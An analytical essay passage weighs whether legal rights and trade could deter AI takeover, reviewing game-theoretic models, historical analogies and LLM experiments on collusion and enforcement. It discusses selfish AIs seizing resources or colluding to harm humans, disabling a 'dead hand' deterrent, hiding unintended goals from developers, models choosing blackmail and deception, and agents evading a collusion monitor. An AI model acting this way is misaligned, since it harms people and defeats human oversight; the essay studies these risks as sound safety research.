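This calculation leaves out impatience. According to Salib and Goldstein, allowing for it would generally just require more trades, but that is true only up to a point, because if each trade counts for slightly less than the one before, even an endless series can have a finite total. For trades worth 3 to add up to 5,000, each has to count for at least 0.9994 as much as the previous one. Partners who trade every day can meet this condition even if next year matters to them only about 80 percent as much as this year, but for partners who trade once a month, next year has to matter more than 99 percent as much.

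Some invented figures illustrate how much depends on continuing trade. Suppose an AI could seize what humans own for a one-off gain of 40, but all trade would then end. Suppose also that it values a gain in any year at 0.9 times the same gain a year earlier.

| Trade is worth, per year | Total value of continuing trade | Value of seizure | A selfish AI prefers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 | 40 | trade |
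| 4 | 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 | 40 | do either |
| 2 | 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 | 40 | seize |

Humans have less to offer the AI in the bottom row than in the top one, though the AI is no stronger or crueller. Humans could instead try to make seizure less attractive. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system that would destroy resources valuable to AIs after a takeover. If that cut the gain from seizure to 15, even trade worth 2 a year would be enough to keep the peace. But such a system could go off by mistake, and a capable AI would try to disable it before attempting a takeover.

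Another simplification is that the reward for attacking stays at 5,000 however rich trade makes the other side. In practice, trade would give both sides more to lose from a war and more to steal.

Even when trade is worth more than a successful attack, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking, so peace depends on each side expecting peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein argue that law would help even if it could not change what each side stood to gain. By giving AIs enforceable rights, humans would signal that they meant to trade. How much AIs believed that signal would depend on how humans had treated similar promises. The United States, for example, signed treaties with Native nations for decades while it was gaining the power to break them.

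Salib and Goldstein argue that trade brings peace, citing research on relations between nations, including a survey that found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But the results of such studies depend heavily on which measures and control variables they use, and a large country that trades with a small one usually has little to lose by attacking it.

They also cite the economist Saumitra Jha's *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), which found that Indian towns that had been medieval ports had fewer riots between Hindus and Muslims centuries later. Jha attributed this to Muslims' advantages in overseas trade, which their Hindu neighbours could neither copy nor seize. This supports the idea that trade can keep peace between groups with different beliefs. However, humans would need a similar advantage over AI systems, and companies are training those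 systems to do as much human work as possible.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs every human right. They think rights to improve their own abilities, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private would make humans less safe, because each could let AIs gain power quickly or in secret. They take no firm position on whether AIs should vote. They point out that foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants usually keep their property without having a vote, because a government that taxed it all away would lose the benefit of their business. That incentive did not protect the Cherokee, who also had no vote, because Georgia wanted their land more than their business.

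Property could also help AIs gather the means for a takeover. Salib and Goldstein reply that AIs would still keep the peace if they gained more from it than from winning a war, and that the law could make AIs' rights conditional on not building the power to harm humans. That condition would protect humans only as long as humans could enforce it.

### Would an AI trust a promise of payment?

A company could offer to pay its AI systems without any change in the law, for example by promising money or computing time to a system that admits to having goals its makers did not intend. Barnett argues that such promises are not credible without legal backing. A system that cannot own property cannot be sure it will be able to spend its reward. It may also expect the company to deactivate it as soon as it confesses, which would stop it from pursuing its goals in the meantime.

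He compares its position to that of a person whom aliens created in a laboratory. The aliens promise to pay her if she admits she disagrees with their aims, but they may freeze her first and revive her later. She would have good reason to hide her disagreement.

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. He agreed that payments would work better if courts enforced them, but he thought Barnett overstated the difference. Every deal carries some risk that the other party will default, and people often make deals they could not enforce in court. Legal rights would reduce the risk for an AI, but a later government might take those rights away. Shlegeris would like companies to treat AI systems somewhat as banks treat tellers, by paying them and also taking precautions against theft.

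The history of weaker groups supports Shlegeris's point that legal rights make a difference of degree. A new rule raised migrants' pay in the Emirates, where officials applied it, but the Cherokee gained nothing from a court ruling that the president ignored. An AI would have to judge whether officials would protect it from a company that wanted to delete it. A company could build trust by paying earlier systems in full, but later systems might find this hard to verify, especially if developers also tested AIs' honesty with fake offers.

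Some American legislatures are moving in the opposite direction from Barnett's proposal. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny AI systems legal personhood, the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. Both laws also deny it to animals and parts of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or serving as company directors. Under rules like these, an AI that accepted a company's promise of payment would have to trust the company to keep it.

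Salib and Goldstein's argument requires only that AIs respond to incentives, not that they be conscious. They note that corporations already have private-law rights, even though they are not human and pursue goals of their own. But people run corporations, and a court can fine or imprison those people. To punish an AI, a court would need some way to stop copies of it from carrying on elsewhere.

### What a selfish superintelligence might want from humans

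Courts matter less once an AI is strong enough to ignore them. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Thompson (2025) asks what might restrain such an AI. He assumes that it gives no weight to human welfare and seeks resources in the most efficient way. In his example, the AI makes paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own.

He starts with an AI that humans can still punish. If humans would lose less by punishing theft than by putting up with it, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead of stealing it. He then removes this protection and looks for others.

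Suppose several AIs each dominate a different area, and humans can move from one to another. An AI that takes everything drives people away to its rivals. Say it could take 100 this year, after which most people would leave and it would get 20 a year. If it takes only 40, everybody stays and it gets 40 every year. Thompson's condition for restraint is

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*,

where *S* is what the AI gets by taking everything at once, *s* is its yearly income afterwards, *T* is its yearly income from moderate theft, and *δ* is the weight it gives next year relative to this one. With these numbers, *δ* × 80 must be at least 60, so the AI holds back if next year matters to it at least 75 percent as much as this year.

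Workers who can change employers offer the closest historical parallel. But planters in the American South persuaded legislatures to fine anyone who hired away another planter's labourer, and rival AIs might reach a similar agreement. The argument also assumes that people can take their ability to produce with them, as migrant workers can. The Cherokee, for example, could not take their farmland to Oklahoma.

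For the case where humans cannot leave, Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A ruler who expects to collect taxes for many years benefits from keeping his subjects productive, because people who lose everything stop working hard. The condition for restraint is the same as before, except that *s* is now the yearly income from people who have given up. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. It might enslave humans, but he argues that it would give them food, healthcare and education if that made them produce more.

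The history of the British Caribbean gives little support for that hope. The 1807 ban on importing slaves gave planters a strong financial reason to treat their slaves better, but they did not. An AI might calculate its interests better than the planters did, but one that expected a newer model to replace it soon might be less patient than Thompson supposes.

Patience protects humans only if taking everything lowers the AI's future income. Suppose the AI in the example could clear people off the land and earn 60 a year by running its own machines there. It would get 100 at once and 60 a year afterwards, compared with 40 a year from taxing humans. It would take everything however patient it was, and greater patience would make seizure more attractive. Settlers in Georgia faced a similar choice, and they wanted to farm Cherokee land themselves rather than live on a share of what the Cherokee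 grew.

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything from humans. Humans expect it to steal any surplus, so they produce just enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined yet, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. It will pay if the zinc is worth the wait. Suppose zinc from humans is worth 10 to the AI on delivery, and looking elsewhere is worth 8 today. The AI then pays as long as the delay reduces the value of the zinc by no more than 20 percent.

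This last case draws on *Trading with Bandits* (2007), in which the economist Peter Leeson studied trade in west-central Africa shortly before colonial rule. Armed middlemen were strong enough to rob the producers they visited. Producers discouraged robbery by taking payment in advance and delivering the goods later, so a middleman who had paid needed the producer to stay alive and keep working. The comparison fails if the AI can force people to work. In the model, it can seize zinc but cannot make anyone mine it. Slave owners could seize goods and force people to work, and a superintelligence that could watch every worker would probably find this easier than they did.

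Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires three failures at once: humans cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This holds only if the AI continues to need what humans produce. He cites Anderson and McChesney's work on settlers and Native Americans, among other studies, to support the general point that people can cooperate without a government. But their model also explains how trade gave way to war when someone other than the settlers began to pay for the army.

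### Would AIs still need human work?

The AI researcher Katja Grace's answer to the objection that humans do not trade with ants resembles Barnett's answer about mosquitoes. In *We Don't Trade with Ants* (2023), she argued that humans would gladly trade with ants if they could. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, keep other insects off crops, mend cracks that human hands can't reach and agree to stay out of kitchens, and they might accept sugar as payment. Humans can't take most of these services by force, and they can't negotiate for them because they can't talk to ants. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so the comparison does not show that they can't trade. But ants would make attractive trading partners partly because nobody can build a machine that does an ant's work as cheaply, whereas AIs might be able to build machines that do human work.

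Salib and Goldstein argue that trade could survive even then because of comparative advantage, which means that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, a lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour could prepare her tax return in half an hour, but she would lose 500 dollars in fees, so she pays a slower accountant 300 dollars to do it. Similarly, an AI with the goal of discovering prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers so that it could devote its own capacity to mathematics.

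Unlike Alice, an AI can copy itself, so it doesn't have to run out of time. Salib and Goldstein reply that every copy needs chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, people remain useful because they can look after servers without using any chips. If energy is scarce, people use energy that the AI needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that a selfish AI would then have good reason to take over the world's power supply and let humans starve.

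Comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage, even if chips are the scarce resource. An AI would pay no more for an hour of human work than the value of the computing time it saved. Salib and Goldstein think that value could be high, since a working chip might be very valuable to an AI. But if the AI could build more chips cheaply, the saving might fall from 50 dollars an hour to 50 cents. Hiring people would still save the AI money, but they could not live on the pay.

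Comparative advantage also does not protect people from force. Enslaved people in the Caribbean did work that planters valued highly, and in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers use more coercion when what workers produce becomes more valuable. In the contract game, AIs can attack humans or trade with them, but they cannot use threats to make humans work.

Humans might also lose influence without an attack. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they depended on people. Companies needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI systems take over more of these roles, strikes and tax revolts threaten governments less, and governments have less reason to listen to their citizens. Companies that run on AI could also use their wealth to influence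 laws and public opinion, making it harder for voters to reverse the change. Private-law rights for AIs would not stop this and might speed it up, because AIs could then keep the wealth they created.

Some historical evidence supports this argument. Workers in the Emirates earned more once employers had to worry about losing them, and Canada's government gave soldiers' female relatives the vote when it wanted support for conscription. But people can have power without being needed as workers. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments hesitate to cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers and have children who care about them. It is hard to predict whether votes would still protect humans if machines produced nearly everything, because no electorate has been in that position.

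### Collusion and extortion

The games discussed so far mostly leave out how AIs would deal with each other. Byrnes argued that AIs which cared nothing for humans would all gain by agreeing to kill them and divide their property, and that very capable systems should be able to reach such an agreement. Since war is wasteful, a bargain that included humans could in theory be even better for everyone. But it would amount to extortion, because humans would be giving things up to avoid being attacked. As the AIs stood to lose less from war and humans had less to offer, the AIs would demand more, until humans had nothing left to give.

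In other cases, no bargain would be possible. In one of Byrnes's examples, an AI could double its wealth by starting a pandemic that killed the people mismanaging their side of a joint contract, with a 40 percent chance of getting caught. It cannot offer to cancel the pandemic for a fee without revealing its plan, so it may go ahead. If humans did pay one AI to refrain, another could make the same threat five minutes later and demand far more.

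Thompson is more optimistic about paying AIs to avoid harm. He suggests that humans could bribe an AI that had no interest in their property to reduce harmful side effects such as pollution, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay if the harm was greater. But they would need something that the AI wanted.

Barnett replied that extortion would probably not leave humans worse off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would make the economy much richer. He admitted that he had not fully defended this claim. He also suggested that AIs might adopt rules against harming less capable agents, since each AI could expect newer systems to overtake it. He compared this to how younger adults protect old people because they know they will grow old too.

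But AIs could protect outdated AIs without protecting humans, just as European empires spared each other's colonies while conquering other peoples. Byrnes doubted that AIs would feel bound by norms as most people do, and thought only enforcement would restrain them. The AIs that enforce a rule could also join a coalition to abolish it.

A coalition of AIs plotting against humans would have to agree on how to divide what it took, and its weaker members might fear that the others would turn on them next. Humans could reward an AI that reported the plot, and the reward would be worth more to an AI with a legal right to keep it.

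Shlegeris thought collusion among AIs was more likely than Barnett did. He attributed the disagreement mostly to Barnett's expectation that AI capabilities would grow gradually and spread across many systems. If most AIs were copies of one system with the same goals, they would have little reason to betray each other. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first human-level AIs will act as a single player.

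## Whether people and AI systems keep rules without enforcement

A law that lets AI systems own property and make contracts has little effect unless judges hear the cases, officials collect the damages, and both refuse bribes. Byrnes and Barnett disagree about why people mostly do these jobs honestly, and therefore about whether AI systems would. Byrnes thinks nearly everyone has an inborn motive to follow norms, which AI systems may lack. Barnett thinks people learned to follow norms because doing so benefits them, and that AI systems in similar situations would learn to do the same.

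### Why most judges are honest

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, describes an inborn motive he calls Approval Reward. In his account, people feel good when someone they are dealing with seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. They have these feelings even when they are alone and only imagine what others would think. As a result, they take pride in keeping a rule in private and will spend their own time and money punishing those who break it.

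Byrnes's rough guess is that about 99 percent of people have this motive. He thinks it explains how almost all of a country's police officers, judges and tax inspectors can come to be honest. The few corrupt ones still cause trouble, but the honest ones can find and remove them.

A hypothetical example shows how much may depend on the share of officials who are honest. Suppose a company can gain 100 by cheating a customer, and the penalty is 500. The company pays the penalty only if a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge all do their jobs, and a dishonest one will drop the case for a tiny bribe.

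| Share of officials who are honest | Chance that all three are honest | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 485 | No |
| 80% | 51% | 256 | No |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.5 | Yes |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | Yes |

A larger penalty would stop the cheating in the third row, but not in the last, where nobody would ever impose it.

A defender of Barnett's view could answer that selfish officials will also do their jobs if other officials watch them. Byrnes replies that the watchers could take bribes too, or join the people they are watching. He points to organisations run through cryptocurrency software, whose designers treat every participant as a potential thief. He thinks these organisations have done little of note outside their own networks, because doing anything in the physical world requires trusting somebody. He adds that a good constitution does not quickly make a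 corrupt country run like Switzerland. But new constitutions also fail for other reasons, such as the military defeat that ended Afghanistan's.

Barnett argues that people rarely look for clever ways to cheat because cheating usually fails, since societies have developed ways to punish it. If cheating reliably worked, he argues, people would copy successful cheats until dishonesty became normal. He accepts that some motives are inborn, but thinks these are mostly basic and physical, such as preferring a warm room to a cold one. He thinks people came to respect property and contracts because these were useful, so he expects AI systems that have to solve the same problems to acquire similar motives.

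Byrnes replied that culture and human nature work together, and that Barnett was wrong to treat them as alternatives. He argued that people learn their norms from those around them but are born with the wish to follow them. He said that he never considers theft, so he doesn't weigh its benefits against the risk of prison. He also suspected that anyone who seriously studied crime for months would find profitable crimes with hardly any risk of getting caught. This is hard to check because few law-abiding people have tried it. Not looking for such crimes might itself be a sensible habit, if most searches would be a waste of time.

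Both views allow norms to vary between countries, but they differ on whether people will keep a rule that no longer benefits them. If Barnett is right, people should gradually stop keeping it as they notice that nobody gets punished, whereas if Byrnes is right, they may continue as long as they want the approval of others who believe in it.

### Diplomats, dice and lost wallets

Parking in New York provides a test of how officials behave without legal enforcement. Until 2002, United Nations officials in Manhattan received parking tickets, but diplomatic immunity meant nobody could make them pay. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, found that diplomats from countries with more corruption, as measured by existing surveys, left significantly more tickets unpaid. In 2002 the authorities gained the power to confiscate violators' diplomatic plates, and unpaid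 violations dropped sharply.

Diplomats' parking behavior during the years of immunity supports Byrnes's claim that people often keep rules without enforcement. Diplomats from less corrupt countries could have parked illegally without having to pay fines, and Fisman and Miguel's *Cultures of Corruption*, an earlier version of the study, reports that the differences between countries persisted over time. If people obeyed rules only when it benefited them, the more law-abiding diplomats should eventually have parked illegally as often as the others. However, they may have worried about embarrassing their foreign ministries, which could still discipline them.

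Barnett can point out that the diplomats' behaviour varied with their home countries, which is what we would expect if people learn their norms. He can also point out that their behaviour changed quickly in 2002, when the city introduced a new penalty. Diplomats who had ignored parking rules for years could hardly have acquired new moral values that fast. But the study counted unpaid tickets, so some diplomats may have kept parking illegally and started paying their tickets.

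The earlier version of the study also found more violations among diplomats from countries where the public viewed the United States less favourably. All the diplomats had the same immunity, so the difference may have come from how they felt about their hosts. This resembles the historical cases in which a strong group kept its rules towards people it respected and broke them towards others.

In *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations Across Societies* (2016), Simon Gächter and Jonathan Schulz measured honesty when nobody could detect a lie. Students in 23 countries rolled a die twice in private and were asked to report the first roll. A report of one to five earned that many units of money, and a six earned nothing. The average payment would be about 2.5 if everyone told the truth and 5 if everyone claimed to have rolled a five.

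The students claimed more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. But even there they claimed much less than they could have. Their claims were closer to the average of 3.47 that people would earn by reporting the better of their two rolls, which is cheating, although they did roll the number they report. The experimenters could not have punished anyone for lying, so many students must have cared about being honest, or about being able to think of themselves as honest. This fits Byrnes's account, while the differences between countries suggest that people learn from those around them how much cheating is acceptable. The students were too young to have caused the corruption in the national figures, which dated from 2003, so their society more likely influenced them than the reverse.

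*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested whether more people cheat when they stand to gain more, as they should if only fear of the consequences stops them. The researchers handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at public and private institutions in 40 countries and recorded whether the recipient contacted the owner. According to the University of Michigan, 40 percent did so when the wallet held no money and 51 percent when it held a small sum. The rate was higher with money in 38 of the 40 countries. It reached 72 percent for a larger sum, but the researchers tried that in only three countries, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the other two.

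Neither economists nor the public had predicted this result. Maréchal's explanation is that people dislike seeing themselves as thieves, and keeping a wallet feels more like theft when there is money in it. PBS's *Humans are surprisingly honest when it comes to returning lost wallets* describes a further test in which only some wallets contained a key. People were more likely to contact the owner if the wallet had a key, which was useless to them but valuable to the owner. So some of them probably cared about the owner as well as their self-image.

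The returned wallets are evidence against the simplest version of Barnett's argument, in which honesty lasts because cheating fails, since keeping the money would often have succeeded. But the standard small sum was about 13 dollars, and people who would return that to a stranger might still take land or wages worth thousands. Many of the settlers who took Creek land in Alabama, for example, were probably honest with their neighbours.

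Penalties can also weaken a norm. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where teachers had to wait with the children when parents came late. Six centres introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents eventually about doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. There was no such rise at the four centres without a fine.

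Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. Or they may have feared some unknown response, such as the centre refusing to keep their child, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. The first explanation supports Byrnes, because it means a moral motive had kept parents on time better than the fine did. The second assumes only that parents acted out of self-interest and learned more about the consequences of being late. Under either explanation, the fine was small, and a much larger one would probably have brought parents in on time, just as the threat of losing their licence plates changed how diplomats behaved.

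### GPT-4o in economic games

The human studies suggest that most people have some motive to keep rules when nobody can punish them, though its strength depends on where they grew up. Whether AI systems have anything similar may depend on how companies build them. Byrnes accepts that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, behave to some extent as if they wanted approval, because they learn largely by imitating people. He takes no position on whether this would last in more powerful models, because he doesn't expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence. He expects that level of intelligence to come from systems that learn mainly by reinforcement, repeating whatever earns a reward. He says such a system would care about approval only if its programmers built that in, and that nobody yet knows how to do so.

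*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2025) measured how OpenAI's language model GPT-4o treats a partner it could exploit. The model played 18 short games in each of 50 sessions, and the researchers compared its choices with those of 112 people who had played the same games in an earlier study. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player chooses whether to cooperate, and the other sees that choice before deciding whether to cooperate too. If the first player cooperates, the second earns more by not cooperating.

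The researchers then estimated how much weight each kind of player seemed to give to three concerns besides its own earnings. The first was a dislike of earning more than the other player, which they called guilt, and the second was a dislike of earning less, which they called envy. The third, Kantian morality, was a concern for what would happen if everyone acted as the player did.

| | GPT-4o | People |
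|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 97% | 30% |
| Cooperates after the other player has cooperated | 98% | 31% |
| Weight on guilt | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Weight on envy | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Weight on Kantian morality | 0.05 | 0.10 |

In one version of the game, each player gets 45 points if both cooperate. If the second player betrays the first, the second gets 90 and the first gets 10, a gap of 80 points. With the human guilt weight, and leaving out Kantian morality, guilt subtracts 0.24 × 80 = 19.2 points from the value of betrayal. Betrayal is then worth 70.8 to the second player, still more than the 45 from cooperating. With GPT-4o's weight, guilt subtracts 48.8, so betrayal is worth only 41.2, less than cooperating. In this version, 15 percent of people repaid cooperation with cooperation, compared with 90 percent of GPT-4o's answers.

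The weights only summarise GPT-4o's choices, and Lu and colleagues warn that they may not describe anything inside the model, so they don't show that GPT-4o is kinder than people. GPT-4o hardly responded to changes in the payoffs. When the reward for mutual cooperation rose from 45 to 75 and the reward for betrayal stayed at 90, the share of people who repaid cooperation rose from 15 to 40 percent, while GPT-4o stayed close to 100 percent. It may have been following a fixed rule to cooperate. It also predicted that only about two-thirds of other players would repay cooperation, although it nearly always did so itself.

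The estimates also differ between versions of the research. In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu estimate a guilt weight of 0.67 and a Kantian weight that could be zero. They call assistants like GPT-4o "nice but naïve".

The games are weak evidence of what a model would do with real power. The points stood for imaginary money, and raising the value of each point from 50 cents to 5,000 dollars did not change how GPT-4o played. The model had no memory from one game to the next, so it could not build a reputation or learn from a betrayal. It also had to answer in at most 20 characters, which left it no room to reason about its choice.

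By contrast, two OpenAI models trained to reason before answering, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated, except that they accepted other players' offers in a bargaining game. This looks like the change Byrnes expects when AI systems rely less on imitating people and more on working out how to get results. But these models were specialised for science and coding, and may have treated the games as maths puzzles whose correct answer was the selfish one. All three models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

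However, a small amount of training can change a model's apparent values. Lu and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o on examples of selfish choices and another on choices that followed Kantian reasoning. According to Chen and colleagues, a few hundred examples were enough to produce distinct types of player, whereas simply telling GPT-4o to be selfish or moral had much less effect. This gives some support to the hope of training AI systems to care about others, but someone else might be able to remove that concern with another few hundred examples.

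Lu and colleagues also had their models set prices for two competing firms. When the instructions implicitly encouraged high prices, the original GPT-4o charged the most, close to what a monopolist would charge. It had been very generous to its partners in the games, but its prices were the worst for customers, who had no part in the decision. The copy trained on selfish choices charged less, and the one trained on Kantian choices charged the least, though still more than a competitive price.

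### Written principles and enforced rules

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) also use collusion between AI firms as their test case, and they side with Barnett on how to make AI systems behave. Their paper, *Institutional AI*, argues that training cannot guarantee good behaviour, because a system may learn a goal its developers did not intend or set its principles aside when they conflict with its goals. The paper cites simulations in which leading models chose blackmail and deception while acknowledging that they were breaking the rules. Systems that behave well alone may also collude when they interact. The paper therefore proposes using monitoring, rewards and sanctions to change what AI agents gain from breaking rules, while developers continue to train them as well as they can.

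The central device is a "governance graph", a public list of the positions an agent can be in and the events that move it from one to another. An agent in good standing receives a warning if the monitoring program finds evidence of a violation. Further violations lead to fines and then suspension, and good behaviour restores its good standing. The agents can see the rules and their own position. Software applies the penalties and keeps a permanent record.

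In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated market. Two AI-run firms each decided how much of two goods to produce, and each good's price fell as their combined output of it rose. Each firm could make one good more cheaply than its rival. They could compete in both goods or split the market, with each firm making only one.

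Figures from an earlier study that the experiment followed show why firms are tempted to divide the market. Two firms can each make two goods, and each firm has a different good that it makes for 40 dollars a unit instead of 50. The price of each good is 100 dollars minus half the total output of that good. If the firms compete in both goods, the price settles at about 63 dollars, and each firm makes about 1,444 dollars a round. If each firm makes only the good it produces more cheaply, it can charge 70 dollars and earn 1,800. Collusion therefore earns each firm about 356 dollars more a round, and customers pay higher prices.

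A selfish firm will compete if

*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit from collusion, *p* is the chance that the monitor detects it and triggers a penalty, and *S* is the expected size of that penalty. In the experiment, the lowest fine was 35 percent of a round's profit, which would be 630 dollars here. It would deter collusion only if the chance of a penalty was at least 56 percent. The next fine, 75 percent of profit, would work with a chance of about 26 percent.

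The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms had no rules about collusion. In the second, their instructions included written principles that forbade it, with no penalty for breaking them. In the third, they faced the monitoring program and its fines. Each firm used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some pairs of firms used the same model, and others used two different ones.

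| | No rules | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

Written principles hardly changed how much the models colluded on average, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with them than without. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six pairings of models. This is what the institutional answer predicts, since the same models colluded much less when breaking the rule cost them money.

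But the comparison was not quite even. Before the main experiment, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested several versions of the enforced rules and chose one that worked well. They describe no similar search for the best wording of the written principles. Firms under enforcement also received a notice every round with their current standing and how to improve it, so some of the effect may have come from better guidance rather than the fines. The monitor checked for the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score collusion, so a firm might have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high. Total profits fell by about 16 percent, but that figure reflects the fines as well as any increase in competition.

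The failure of the written principles is also weaker evidence about values than it may seem. The developers had not trained these models to think collusion wrong. The researchers told them to maximise profit and then added written instructions not to collude, so the experiment mostly shows which of the two instructions the models followed. A model trained for months to care about customers might respond differently, as the pricing test with the retrained copies of GPT-4o suggests.

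There is also little sign that the agents came to accept the rule. The system imposed 427 fines over the 90 runs and issued at least one warning or penalty in 81 of them. Barnett expects AI systems to acquire norms in situations where norms are advantageous. The researchers ran the three conditions separately, so they couldn't test this. They would have to switch off the fines partway through a run and see whether the firms went back to dividing the market.

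Byrnes's main objection is about who does the enforcing, which the experiment was designed to leave out. A fixed program looked for collusion, and other software imposed the fines. The firms could not bribe, threaten or switch off these programs. This is equivalent to the police officer, the prosecutor and the judge in the earlier example all being honest. The result supports Barnett's claim that selfish agents will respond to honest enforcement, which Byrnes need not deny. If AI systems became the police officers and judges, somebody would still have to make sure they did their jobs.

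### If many AI agents broke a rule together

The market experiment had only two firms at a time, whereas Byrnes also worries about large coalitions. Suppose a company has 1,000 AI agents negotiating with its suppliers and scores each agent on the money it saves. The company forbids the agents to share suppliers' confidential prices, but nobody checks, and after a month 600 of them are trading prices with each other.

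Byrnes could say that the 600 behaved as he fears, since they broke the rule together once it was useful. If 60 percent of a city's police officers joined a burglary, few people would say that the other officers had the problem under control.

Barnett could reply that these agents had little reason to obey, because they owned nothing they could lose, they had no legal claim to a reward for good behaviour, and nobody was checking. His proposal would give them a stake in the law. In the market experiment, too, models usually colluded until somebody fined them.

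This reply is less convincing if the agents want only a high score, because wages or property might not satisfy them. A right to own property restrains an agent only if it wants something it can buy or fears losing what it has. The company could instead make the score depend on obeying the rule, but that would work only if it could detect violations.

It is just as hard to tell why the 400 other agents kept the rule. Some may have thought it wrong to share the prices. Others may never have had a useful price to share, or may not have known that other agents were trading them. To find out, researchers would need to give the same agents the same opportunity to share prices, with and without a penalty they believed in, and then remove the penalty.
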